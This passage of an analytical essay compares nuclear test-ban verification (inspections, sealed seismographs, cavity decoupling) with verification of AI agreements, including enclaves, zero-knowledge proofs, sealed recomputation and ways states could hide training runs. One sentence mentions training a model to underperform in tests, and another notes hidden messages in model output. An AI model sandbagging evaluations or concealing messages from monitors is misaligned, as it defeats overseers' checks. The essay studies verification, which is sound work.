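The two sides also disagreed about who could send inspectors. In 1958 the Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, which could have sent hundreds of foreigners across Soviet territory in a year with many earthquakes. The Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member state, so a violator could have blocked the inspection of its own test.

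When the scientists met again in late 1959, they argued over which events should qualify for inspection. Soviet delegates wanted to inspect only events that showed positive signs of being an explosion. Western delegates replied that nobody knew of any such signs, and wanted to inspect any event that could not be shown to be an earthquake. Soviet delegates objected that this would put most recorded events under suspicion. In February 1960 the Soviet Union proposed rules that would have excluded an event if, for example, its source was more than 60 km deep, or if within 48 hours seismologists had identified it as a foreshock or aftershock of another earthquake.

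A quota avoided much of this argument, because the inspecting side could use its visits as it liked without proving anything first. But the inspected state's adversary still chose the sites. In 1962 eight neutral states proposed giving that choice to an international scientific commission. The Western draft treaty of August 1962 provided for such a commission, with four Western members, four Eastern and seven non-aligned, but the Western powers would not let it decide which events to inspect.

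Soviet negotiators feared that inspectors would spy. Their country was far more closed than the United States, so inspectors could learn more there. A 1960 Pentagon study can't have reassured them. It estimated that 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion, partly because it assumed that the United States would build large airfields there to supply the posts. The US government soon declared the study invalid. Two years later, American negotiators offered to hold most inspections in a part of Siberia that rarely has earthquakes, and only a few in the heart of the country. Moscow rejected both this offer and the August draft, saying that the West could use inspections for espionage.

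At a 1962 Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on arms control, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed getting around the problem with sealed seismographs, soon called black boxes, that would record automatically inside each country. A seismograph is of little use for spying because it records only the movement of the ground. The seal addressed an older Western complaint that a host could falsify a station's readings by switching a few wires.

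That November the Soviet Union proposed black boxes as a replacement for inspections, and later agreed that international staff could help install them. The Western powers were interested in the boxes but wanted to keep inspections. American and Soviet officials then exchanged measurements of background noise at possible sites. By the end of January 1963 the Americans thought seven boxes might be enough, while the Soviets would accept three, coincidentally the same numbers as in the better-known dispute over inspections. More stations inside the country would have left fewer doubtful events, but inspectors would still have been needed to examine the rest.

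### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state that intends to keep an agreement can still have reasons to refuse inspectors, so Soviet complaints about espionage were not necessarily an excuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows this with a model in which state B can secretly build arms and state A wants to stop it. A must be able to see enough to catch B cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. A must not learn so much that it gains a large military advantage over B, which they call the security requirement.

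If B cheats, it pays a cost *k*, and its effort succeeds with probability *λ*. If the effort fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total value that the deal creates for the two states compared with having no deal. Let *G* be how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught it and the deal collapsed. Future gains count for slightly less than present ones, so the model multiplies them by a number *δ* below one. When B admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

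*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, because A can withdraw the benefits of the deal once it detects the effort or sees the finished weapons. The right side is what B can expect to gain. With the invented values *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 1, *G* = 5 and *k* = 0.1, the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81*τ* ≥ 0.35, so A must detect at least 32 percent of failed attempts. The deal fails if A's satellites and spies detect only 20 percent.

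Inspections can raise *τ* above 32 percent. But when A's inspectors check one of B's military bases for banned weapons, they also learn how to attack it, and A may then do better by breaking the deal than by keeping it. If every level of access that would satisfy A also exposes B to this danger, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

In the model, A may miss cheating but never mistakes innocent behaviour for cheating. Test-ban negotiators faced hundreds of supposed false alarms, which created most of the demand for access. The trade-off for a test ban was therefore worse than the model suggests, at least until estimates of their number fell.

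Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The Limited Test Ban Treaty fits this pattern because it did not ban underground tests, the only ones for which the West thought it needed inspectors.

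The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely a monitor has to look. The second, which it calls integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration determines how many unrelated secrets the monitor will see.

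| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little intrusive inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: intensive inspections, which states have accepted | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations the "dead zone". They don't claim that technology alone decides whether states agree, and politics could explain some of the failures. Still, the record is discouraging for anyone who hopes for AI inspections.

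### Inspecting a data centre

A foreign inspector might visit a data centre to check that no training run there has exceeded the size limit set by an agreement. The same data centre might rent chips to a bank, run a popular chatbot and process satellite images for an intelligence agency.

Large data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to tell what happens inside them, because the same chips can handle customers' work or a forbidden training run. Switching between the two requires only different software, whereas a shipyard needs months or years to switch from merchant ships to warships. AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces. By both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, the activity inside the building belongs in the dead zone, even if the building does not. Daley is slightly more hopeful and places large computing clusters uneasily between missile silos, which are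 easy to tell apart and observe, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

The inspector would want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data pass between them and what code they run. According to Daley, the answers could also show how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

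An inspector at the site of a doubtful seismic event would have looked for traces of an explosion in the ground, while the Soviet Union's secrets were in the bases and factories the inspector might see on the way. Careful planning can protect such secrets. In 1958, the experts agreed that flights to collect radioactive debris over a country would use that country's own aircraft and follow a route set in advance, with observers from the other parties on board. Similar planning cannot protect the secrets in a data centre, because the code, data and weights that would prove compliance are themselves secret.

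Confidential reporting could help answer the simpler questions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that data centres could give an international authority a confidential inventory of their chips, servers and networking equipment, as nuclear facilities report their nuclear material. Krawec rates this as hardly feasible for now, because no authority has the power to demand such inventories.

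### Checks that reveal less

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. One approach, template verification, compares the object with a reference warhead taken from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. An information barrier between the detector and the inspector lets only limited information through. But the host may suspect that the barrier leaks secrets, and the inspector may suspect that it gives false results. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a working barrier that contains no digital logic, firmware or programmable parts, so neither side has to check software for hidden functions.

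Most checks on AI are computations, so it is hard to avoid digital equipment in the same way. The nearest counterpart to a black box is a power meter that detects tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes fitting such meters to existing hardware, along with devices that record how much data chips exchange. Like a seismograph, these instruments would reveal little about their surroundings.

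#### Narrow attestations

A chip could sign a statement confirming only that a run stayed below the limit. One such statement reveals very little, but Daley warns that a regular series could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that gaps caused by breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine the statements with satellite images, power data and hiring records, and store everything until better AI systems could analyse it.

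*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial AI service ran the promised model, lists what the design would still disclose. Customers would see the length of the model's hidden reasoning and the timing of its replies, which commercial services already reveal. The public would also learn when the operator updated the model, an upper limit on its size, and when the service declared an outage. The design is meant to hide the total number of requests, how the operator groups them, and which machine handled each one. These disclosures may be harmless for a company, but a government might not want a rival to know the date of every update to a military model.

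#### Secure enclaves

Evaluators could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer could keep the weights secret, the evaluator could keep the test questions secret, and both would see only the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent chips can already do this, though probably not securely enough to withstand every state. *VET Your Agent* (2025) adds that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that attackers have found ways to extract the secret keys that enclaves depend on. In an agreement between the United States and China, one party would probably have to trust a chip designed in the other's country.

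#### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model or the record of a computation without disclosing it. The operator then produces a proof that the committed data satisfy the stated rule. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the data or relying on a trusted chip.

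The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models with billions of parameters, existing systems need hundreds of seconds to prove the answer to a single query. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts the time at about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, one machine would need almost four years to produce a million proofs.

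Other methods need less computation, but they prove less or reveal more. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes one that takes between 0.17 and 0.75 seconds, depending on the length of the output. It proves only that an AI system's recorded output closely matches the output from a second run, so the inspector must trust whoever did the second run to have used the declared model. Anchuri and colleagues instead have the operator commit to every intermediate result of a computation and then disclose a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This avoids the computation needed for a full proof, but the inspector sees the disclosed values and relies on statistical evidence that a different model would have produced different ones.

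The statement being proved can also reveal the secret, even if the proof reveals nothing else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) points out that if only one system could satisfy the published rule, anyone who knows the rule can in principle reconstruct the system. A rule that required laboratories to use one of three approved training methods would reveal less than one that named a single method. Nobody has a general procedure for writing rules that avoid this problem.

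Some claims about AI depend on facts outside the computation, such as a laboratory measurement or an expert's judgement that an answer is dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites results showing that an inspector cannot always check such claims with much less work than the original computation, even when nothing has to be kept secret. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore seem better suited to showing how large a training run was than to showing that a model is safe.

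#### Sealed recomputation

Another approach is to rerun declared work, as in compute accounting, but on a computer that keeps secrets from the inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to collect the evidence, and MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a guarded place to examine it. Together they suggest the following procedure.

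1. Devices at the edge of the data centre copy all the traffic going in and out. The inspector keeps only a timestamp and a hash, which identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The operator keeps the full records and declares what work the site did.
3. The inspector later selects some of the declared jobs. The operator loads their code and data into an isolated auditing computer, which checks them against the stored hashes.
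4. The auditing computer repeats each job and compares the results with the originals.
5. Only an agreed finding, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the auditing computer.

The American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory for thirteen years worked on a similar principle. They checked what came out of the gate, so they didn't need to watch the production line.

The comparison in step 4 has become easier. Small differences between repeated computations used to give a cheating operator an excuse, and could hide secret messages in a model's output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that an inspector who knows certain technical settings can exactly reproduce the output of modern software for running models, so any difference counts as a failure. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that the software needed for this slows its V4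 model very little. The finding covers inference but not training, which is harder to reproduce.

The MIRI design for sealed recomputation repeats the work on several machines, compares their results, and guards the equipment physically, so it does not require a chip that both sides trust. Its weak point is the auditing computer, which may hold a laboratory's most valuable model. If that computer leaks, the rival gets the model, a worse loss than any the Soviet Union risked from a single visit to an earthquake site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests putting such work in neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

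### Daley's feedback loop

Better technology doesn't always make inspection more acceptable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new sensors and data analysis can make arms control harder when they help a monitor spy as well as check compliance. Daley thinks AI could make this problem self-reinforcing.

A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves the other side unsure whether that state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it extracts more from the same data. The inspected state then has to assume that anything it hands over will reveal as much as possible, so it may disclose less to a more capable monitor.

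Daley's remedy is a requirement called "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement, engineers would have to measure how much information each method leaks, including when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. That is a start, but it can't show how a whole system would hold up against a hostile intelligence service, which could also gather information with its own satellites and spies.

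The test-ban talks only partly support Daley's account. Soviet secrecy sustained American doubt, and American critics of a ban used that doubt. Yet the number of inspections the United States demanded fell by almost two-thirds between 1961 and 1963. Research had reduced the number of doubtful events without requiring the Soviet Union to disclose anything, because most of the new instruments were outside its borders. AI monitors mostly cannot rely on instruments outside a country's borders, so a government that wants to interrupt the loop would do well to favour methods that make the evidence clearer without requiring more access, such as exact recomputation.

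### Inspections that no state has to request

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) returns to the old dispute over who may send inspectors. It uses a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a bilateral treaty provides for inspectors, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international organisation in 47 percent of cases. These organisations rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

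For a future AI treaty with many members, the researchers propose a new organisation with a permanent monitoring network. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and could also visit when a member asked. An unusual pattern of computation would also trigger an inspection automatically. They want this because states seldom formally accuse a violator that a great power protects, and with an automatic trigger no government has to take the diplomatic risk of accusing another.

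This is close to what the Western delegates wanted in 1958, and it has the same weakness because an automatic trigger turns every false alarm into an inspection. If the network covered 1,000 innocent data centres, a power test that set off about three false alarms a day at each site would lead to nearly 3,000 inspections a day. With the combined test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the expected number of sites that ever face a false inspection would be at most one. The parties would need to settle the false-alarm rate, using real measurements, before they agreed to the trigger.

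They would also have to keep revising the trigger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work. Staffing may also be difficult, since international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

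Even if no accusation were needed to trigger an inspection, governments would still have to consent. The monitoring network would collect sensitive data about each country's computing capacity, and some of its sources would be voluntary, so a government could withhold them. If an inspection were triggered, that government could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

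## Concealment and what it costs the violator

Quotas and automatic triggers only help if a sensor records the event, so a state planning a secret nuclear test would try to weaken the test's signal. Early in 1959, the RAND physicist Albert Latter worked out a way to do this.

### Muffling an explosion

Engineers normally pack a test device tightly into the rock. This "tamped" explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and produces strong seismic waves. If they instead put the device in a large enough underground cavity, almost all the energy goes into pressurizing the gas inside. The walls give slightly and spring back, and far less energy passes into the rock. This is called cavity decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker it makes the signal. Latter calculated that the factor could reach 300. An explosion of 1.5 megatons, a hundred times the size of the Hiroshima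 bomb, might then look like one of 5 kilotons.

A panel of scientists under Lloyd Berkner, appointed by President Eisenhower's science adviser, was less pessimistic. That March, it reported that an evader could probably reduce the apparent yield about ten-fold, depending on the rock. Soviet officials were outraged, and asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend time and money on ways around it. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva later that year, the Soviet scientists conceded after several meetings that it was valid, but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British delegation had some evidence from small TNT explosions in cavities. In March 1960 the American project COWBOY set off a larger series of chemical explosions. Richards and Zavales describe the results as generally supporting the theory, though with a factor below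 300. Studies alongside COWBOY found that engineers already knew how to make suitable cavities by dissolving the salt in underground salt domes.

The first good measurement of the decoupling factor from a nuclear explosion came in 1966, when the United States tested a 0.38-kiloton device in a salt dome and found a factor of about 70. Ten years later the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity big enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons. The factor was about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

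Suppose a state wants to hide a 1-kiloton test. The explosion would have a seismic magnitude of about 4.4 if it were tamped in hard rock. A decoupling factor of *D* divides the apparent yield by *D* and lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ *D*.

| Basis for the factor | *D* | Apparent yield of 1 kt | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter's theory, 1959 | 300 | 3 tons | 1.9 |
| Carl Romney's testimony to Congress, 1963 | 200 | 5 tons | 2.1 |
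| American nuclear test in salt, 1966 | 70 | 14 tons | 2.6 |
| National Academies' estimate for hard rock, 2012 | 20 to 40 | 25 to 50 tons | 2.8 to 3.1 |
| Soviet nuclear test in salt, 1976 | 15 | 67 tons | 3.2 |
| Berkner Panel, 1959 | 10 | 100 tons | 3.4 |

With the factor measured in 1966, the signal from a 1-kiloton test would be weaker than that of the 30- to 60-ton explosions the treaty's primary network should detect, but with the Berkner Panel's factor, the network would detect the test easily.

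### Why a possible evasion is not yet a practical one

Project DRIBBLE, which was meant to study decoupling for Vela, planned six explosions, some tamped and some decoupled. It ran out of money after some exploratory drilling. When work resumed in September 1962, the planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to make a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity, even though they were working in their own country and did not need to keep the digging secret. The 1966 test instead used a cavity left by a much larger nuclear explosion. A violator could do the same only with a cavity left over from before the ban.

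According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), fully decoupling a 1-kiloton explosion in salt, about a kilometre down, takes a spherical cavity with a radius of 25 metres. The violator would have to remove about 65,000 cubic metres of salt, or roughly 140,000 tonnes, without anyone noticing. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 20 kilotons would take a cavity with 20 times the volume. Pumping in water and pumping out brine makes the digging easier, but few places have salt deposits thick enough. Nobody has decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock.

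A cavity muffles an explosion's seismic waves but doesn't reduce its radioactivity. After a fully decoupled 1-kiloton explosion, gas at about 150 times atmospheric pressure would press on 8,000 square metres of wall, and a single crack could let it out. Some of the methods that seal in a tamped explosion don't work in a cavity. According to Russian papers that the National Academy cites, even ordinary underground tests often leaked, including about half of those at Semipalatinsk and all of those at Novaya Zemlya. Long, narrow cavities are easier to dig than spheres, but they put more stress on the walls and make leaks more likely.

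The violator also has to predict the yield of an untested device. If the yield is larger than planned, the cavity will be too small and the signal stronger than expected, as the Soviet test of 1976 showed.

The National Academy lists ten such questions, from finding the right geology to keeping everyone involved quiet, and argues that an evader needs a good answer to all ten at once. If an evader had a 90 percent chance of overcoming each obstacle, independently of the others, the chance of overcoming all ten would be about 35 percent. Most weapons programmes would also need a series of tests, and some of the risks recur with each test.

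A test hidden among ordinary mine explosions could have a yield of no more than about 10 percent of the total chemical yield, because miners usually fire charges in sequence, which produces seismic waves inefficiently. A single very large charge could hide a larger test, but such blasts are so rare that one would attract attention. An older idea was to wait for a big earthquake and test within minutes. That became much harder once monitors began to use regional waves, which the waves from a distant earthquake don't reliably drown out.

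The National Academy concludes that nobody could reliably hide a decoupled test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. Multiplying a detection threshold of 100 tons by the best measured decoupling factor of 70 gives a higher limit of 7 kilotons, but the Academy thinks hiding a test that large is implausible because of the other obstacles. Fully decoupled tests of 20 or 50 kilotons, which other people have claimed could be hidden, would look like tamped explosions of about 290 and 710 tons, well above the threshold.

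A test of 1 kiloton would still be useful to a state that already has nuclear weapons. According to the National Research Council's 2012 update, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the uses of tests below 100 tons include safety tests and simple low-yield devices, and between 100 tons and 1 kiloton designers could improve some types of weapon. It also repeats the earlier finding that countries with less testing experience are much less likely to hide a significant test successfully. The countries best able to cheat are therefore those that already know most about weapons.

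### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", because of other countries' testing programmes. It was not clear what he meant, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for explosive tests, and that the announcement followed Russian tests of a missile and an underwater drone, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion.

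In February, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near Lop Nor in June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to hide its explosions and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had not directly accused China of violating the CTBT before, although American compliance reports had raised suspicions about both China and Russia since 2019.

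American officials put the magnitude of the alleged test at about 2.75, which would mean a yield of 5 to 22 tons if the explosion was tamped. China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, where the 2012 estimate gives a decoupling factor of 20 to 40. A decoupled test there with that magnitude could have yielded about 100 to 900 tons. This fits the American account, but a small earthquake or a chemical explosion would fit the magnitude just as well.

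NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently detected a signal from the area. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as they often are after an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned, in comments quoted by Arms Control Today, that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, particularly when there is only one good recording. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the images inconclusive. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, by the German research institute SWP, agrees that the seismic evidence is inconclusive, but gives weight to China's failure to offer a convincing explanation. It advises Germany to take seriously the possibility that China conducted more than one nuclear test. Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT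 at 30* in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China or Russia.

Both governments have motives for their claims. Washington made its accusation while calling for a new arms control treaty and threatening to test, and Beijing says the Americans invented it as an excuse for their own tests. If China did test, concealment worked only in part, because the network still recorded a signal at the right place and time, though one too weak to identify. An on-site inspection might have settled whether China tested if the test ban treaty had been in force.

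The dispute has led to some practical steps. In September 2026, the United States set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to learn what a decoupled explosion looks like. Reuters reports that the experiment also used radioactive tracers, and that scientists will use the data to check their models and improve their detection software. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report of confidential talks between the United States and China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that Washington wants each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. Russia said in November that it was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

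### Ways to hide an AI project

An AI developer might disguise a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre, or train a model to underperform in tests. Writers on AI verification also discuss five ways to hide the work from inspectors entirely, which the table describes in general terms.

| Method | Main cost to the violator | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared cluster | chips, buildings and a large power supply | satellites, electricity data, suppliers, builders |
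| Smuggled chips | higher prices, uncertain supply, prosecution of middlemen | customs and bank records, sellers, manufacturers' records |
| Work spread over many sites | slower training, difficult engineering, more people who know | accounts of chip use at each site, network operators, staff |
| More efficient methods | scarce researchers, and computation for their experiments | researchers who move or stop publishing, whistleblowers |
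| Stolen weights | a spying operation that the victim may discover | the victim's security staff, intelligence services |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect violations and how a violator might evade each. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Like the thousands of seismometers that scientists run to study earthquakes, many of these sources exist for other reasons, so a violator can't easily know who is keeping which records.

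An undeclared cluster is the closest parallel to a test cavity because both have to be large. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, not counting the building. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A government can afford this and could put the chips inside an existing industrial site or military base, but it would struggle to keep builders, suppliers and grid operators from knowing that something was there.

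There is good evidence that people can smuggle chips in large numbers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A range that wide means nobody outside the trade knew the total to within a factor of ten. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented company.

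At $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. If they all reached one cluster and ran at the rate assumed for compute accounting, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 14 months. So a single smuggling ring could supply enough chips to exceed a limit the US government once used to identify the most advanced models, and the estimate allows for larger rings. Smuggling chips past export controls may be easier than smuggling them past a treaty, however, because the receiving country has no duty to stop it. A treaty would give that country's customs officers a reason to look for the chips, unless its government was cheating.

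Spreading the work over many sites makes each one less conspicuous, but the chips then have to exchange results over slower connections. The Oxford Martin report assumes, pessimistically, that developers will learn to do this with little loss. Each extra site also adds people who might talk and more records to falsify.

Better methods leave almost no physical trace, but outsiders may notice when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so silence would be a weaker clue today.

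A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the training run. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. No satellite or power meter would record the theft. Those most likely to discover it are probably the developer's security staff, who may prefer not to publicise it, or an intelligence service that later finds the copy in use.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

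People are the only source of evidence that could expose all of these methods. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. With 100 people, it is about 10 percent. A state that punishes leakers harshly could push the individual chance much lower than 0.1 percent. Still, the example shows how much evidence could disappear if AI systems replaced most of a project's engineers.

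Intelligence services have caught test preparations that sensors could not. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, something American intelligence had missed. The warning led to action that stopped the preparations before there was any explosion to detect. However, the South Africans had to work at an identifiable site in open desert, while someone training an AI model could do it in an ordinary office park.

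### Which way the costs are moving

Nuclear tests have become harder to hide. In 1959, Latter's theory seemed to allow secret explosions of more than a megaton. By 2002, after sensors had improved and there had been some practical experience of decoupling, the National Academy put the largest test that could be hidden at 1 or 2 kilotons. A violator must still remove as much salt per kiloton as before, and each new seismometer makes the test harder to hide.

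For AI, by contrast, better algorithms may make concealment easier. The central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. After two years at that rate, the 5,300 smuggled chips would need less than two months, rather than 14, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. They would need about two weeks on the faster estimate and a little over four months on the slower one. In AI, one method of concealment can also make others easier. A developer with a more efficient training method has fewer chips to smuggle and less electricity use to explain, whereas a nuclear violator who combines decoupling with mine blasting has to solve the problems of both.

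The main reply is that the most advanced work keeps needing more chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who will usually reach a new capability first. If the compute used for leading models keeps growing sixteen-fold every two years, a hidden project that starts with 5 percent of the leader's compute and cannot grow would have about 0.3 percent two years later. Better algorithms could let it reach today's dangerous capabilities with less compute, but by then others would have had time to prepare defences.

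Small projects may also gain less from better algorithms than the usual estimates imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested several improvements and found that the largest, the move to the transformer architecture, saves proportionally more computation in bigger training runs. They conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than assumed. Finding new algorithms also takes computation, so a small project would probably have to rely on published or stolen methods.

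This reply is strongest when the leading developers face no limit on their training runs. An agreement that capped those runs would stop the developers from outgrowing a hidden project, which would then only have to exceed the cap. A lower cap would take fewer hidden chips to exceed. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the chips in the Texas case could exceed that in less than five days.

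## How much detection is enough

No monitoring system catches every violation. Measurements can show how likely a nuclear test or a training run of a given size is to escape notice, but a government still has to decide whether to accept that risk. U.S. administrations faced this decision repeatedly over the test ban, even as seismology improved.

### The Bethe Panel, Teller and the Senate

In January 1958 the US National Security Council called for a study of whether anyone could monitor a test ban. The working group that carried it out, usually called the Bethe Panel after its chairman, the physicist Hans Bethe, reported in March. It thought that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, backed by mobile inspection teams and some overflights, would be adequate. It expected the two countries to have about 2,500 disturbances a year above a certain size, which is still classified. Seismologists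 could identify 88 percent of these as earthquakes, which would leave about 300 in doubt.

The panel added that enforcing a ban might not require such a high chance of detection. It might be enough if Soviet leaders found the risk of being caught unacceptable, and that risk would grow quickly if they needed several tests. The panel's CIA member thought that far fewer stations, together with inspectors on the ground, would deter any significant secret programme.

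Richards and Zavales write that the panel judged the risks of a ban to be small and its political advantages large. The report itself doesn't go that far, because the panel's members could not agree whether a ban would help or harm the United States militarily. President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee went further than the panel at a meeting in Puerto Rico in April, concluding that a ban would preserve an American technical lead for at least several years.

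Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted the development of nuclear weapons, objected, not entirely fairly, that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. The panel had noted that compressible material around a bomb could weaken its seismic signal, and that the Soviet Union might test at sea and leave others unable to prove whose bomb it was. After the Conference of Experts that summer, Teller wrote that in the contest between the bootlegger and the police, the bootlegger has a great advantage. He may have been right, but a government can sensibly keep a law that some bootleggers evade, depending on how much harm they do.

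Khrushchev had at first refused to send experts to Geneva, arguing that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower's science advisers came to a similar view of the final decision in a presentation that the secretary of state forwarded to the Atomic Energy Commission in *Letter From Herter to McCone*. They supported more research on seismic detection but expected that, after two years of it, nobody would be able to tell explosions below some yield from earthquakes. The government would then have to make a "purely political decision" about whether to accept possible evasion below that yield, press for more controls, or resume testing small weapons.

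Forty years later, the US Senate faced much the same decision about the CTBT. On 6 October 1999, two societies representing about 4,000 seismologists published a joint position, which the American Institute of Physics reproduced in *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The societies expected the completed network to detect every event of about magnitude 4 or more, which they equated with roughly 1 kiloton. They thought only countries with long testing experience could hide a test, that its yield could be a few kilotons at most, and that nobody could rely on hiding a whole programme. Jeffrey Park, a seismologist at Yale, told reporters that there would always be some yield too small to verify.

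A week later the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, almost entirely along party lines. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States could not be sure of its own warheads without testing them. A senator could accept every figure in the seismologists' statement and still vote against the treaty, because the statement did not settle how much a hidden test of half a kiloton would matter.

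### Verification as a political settlement

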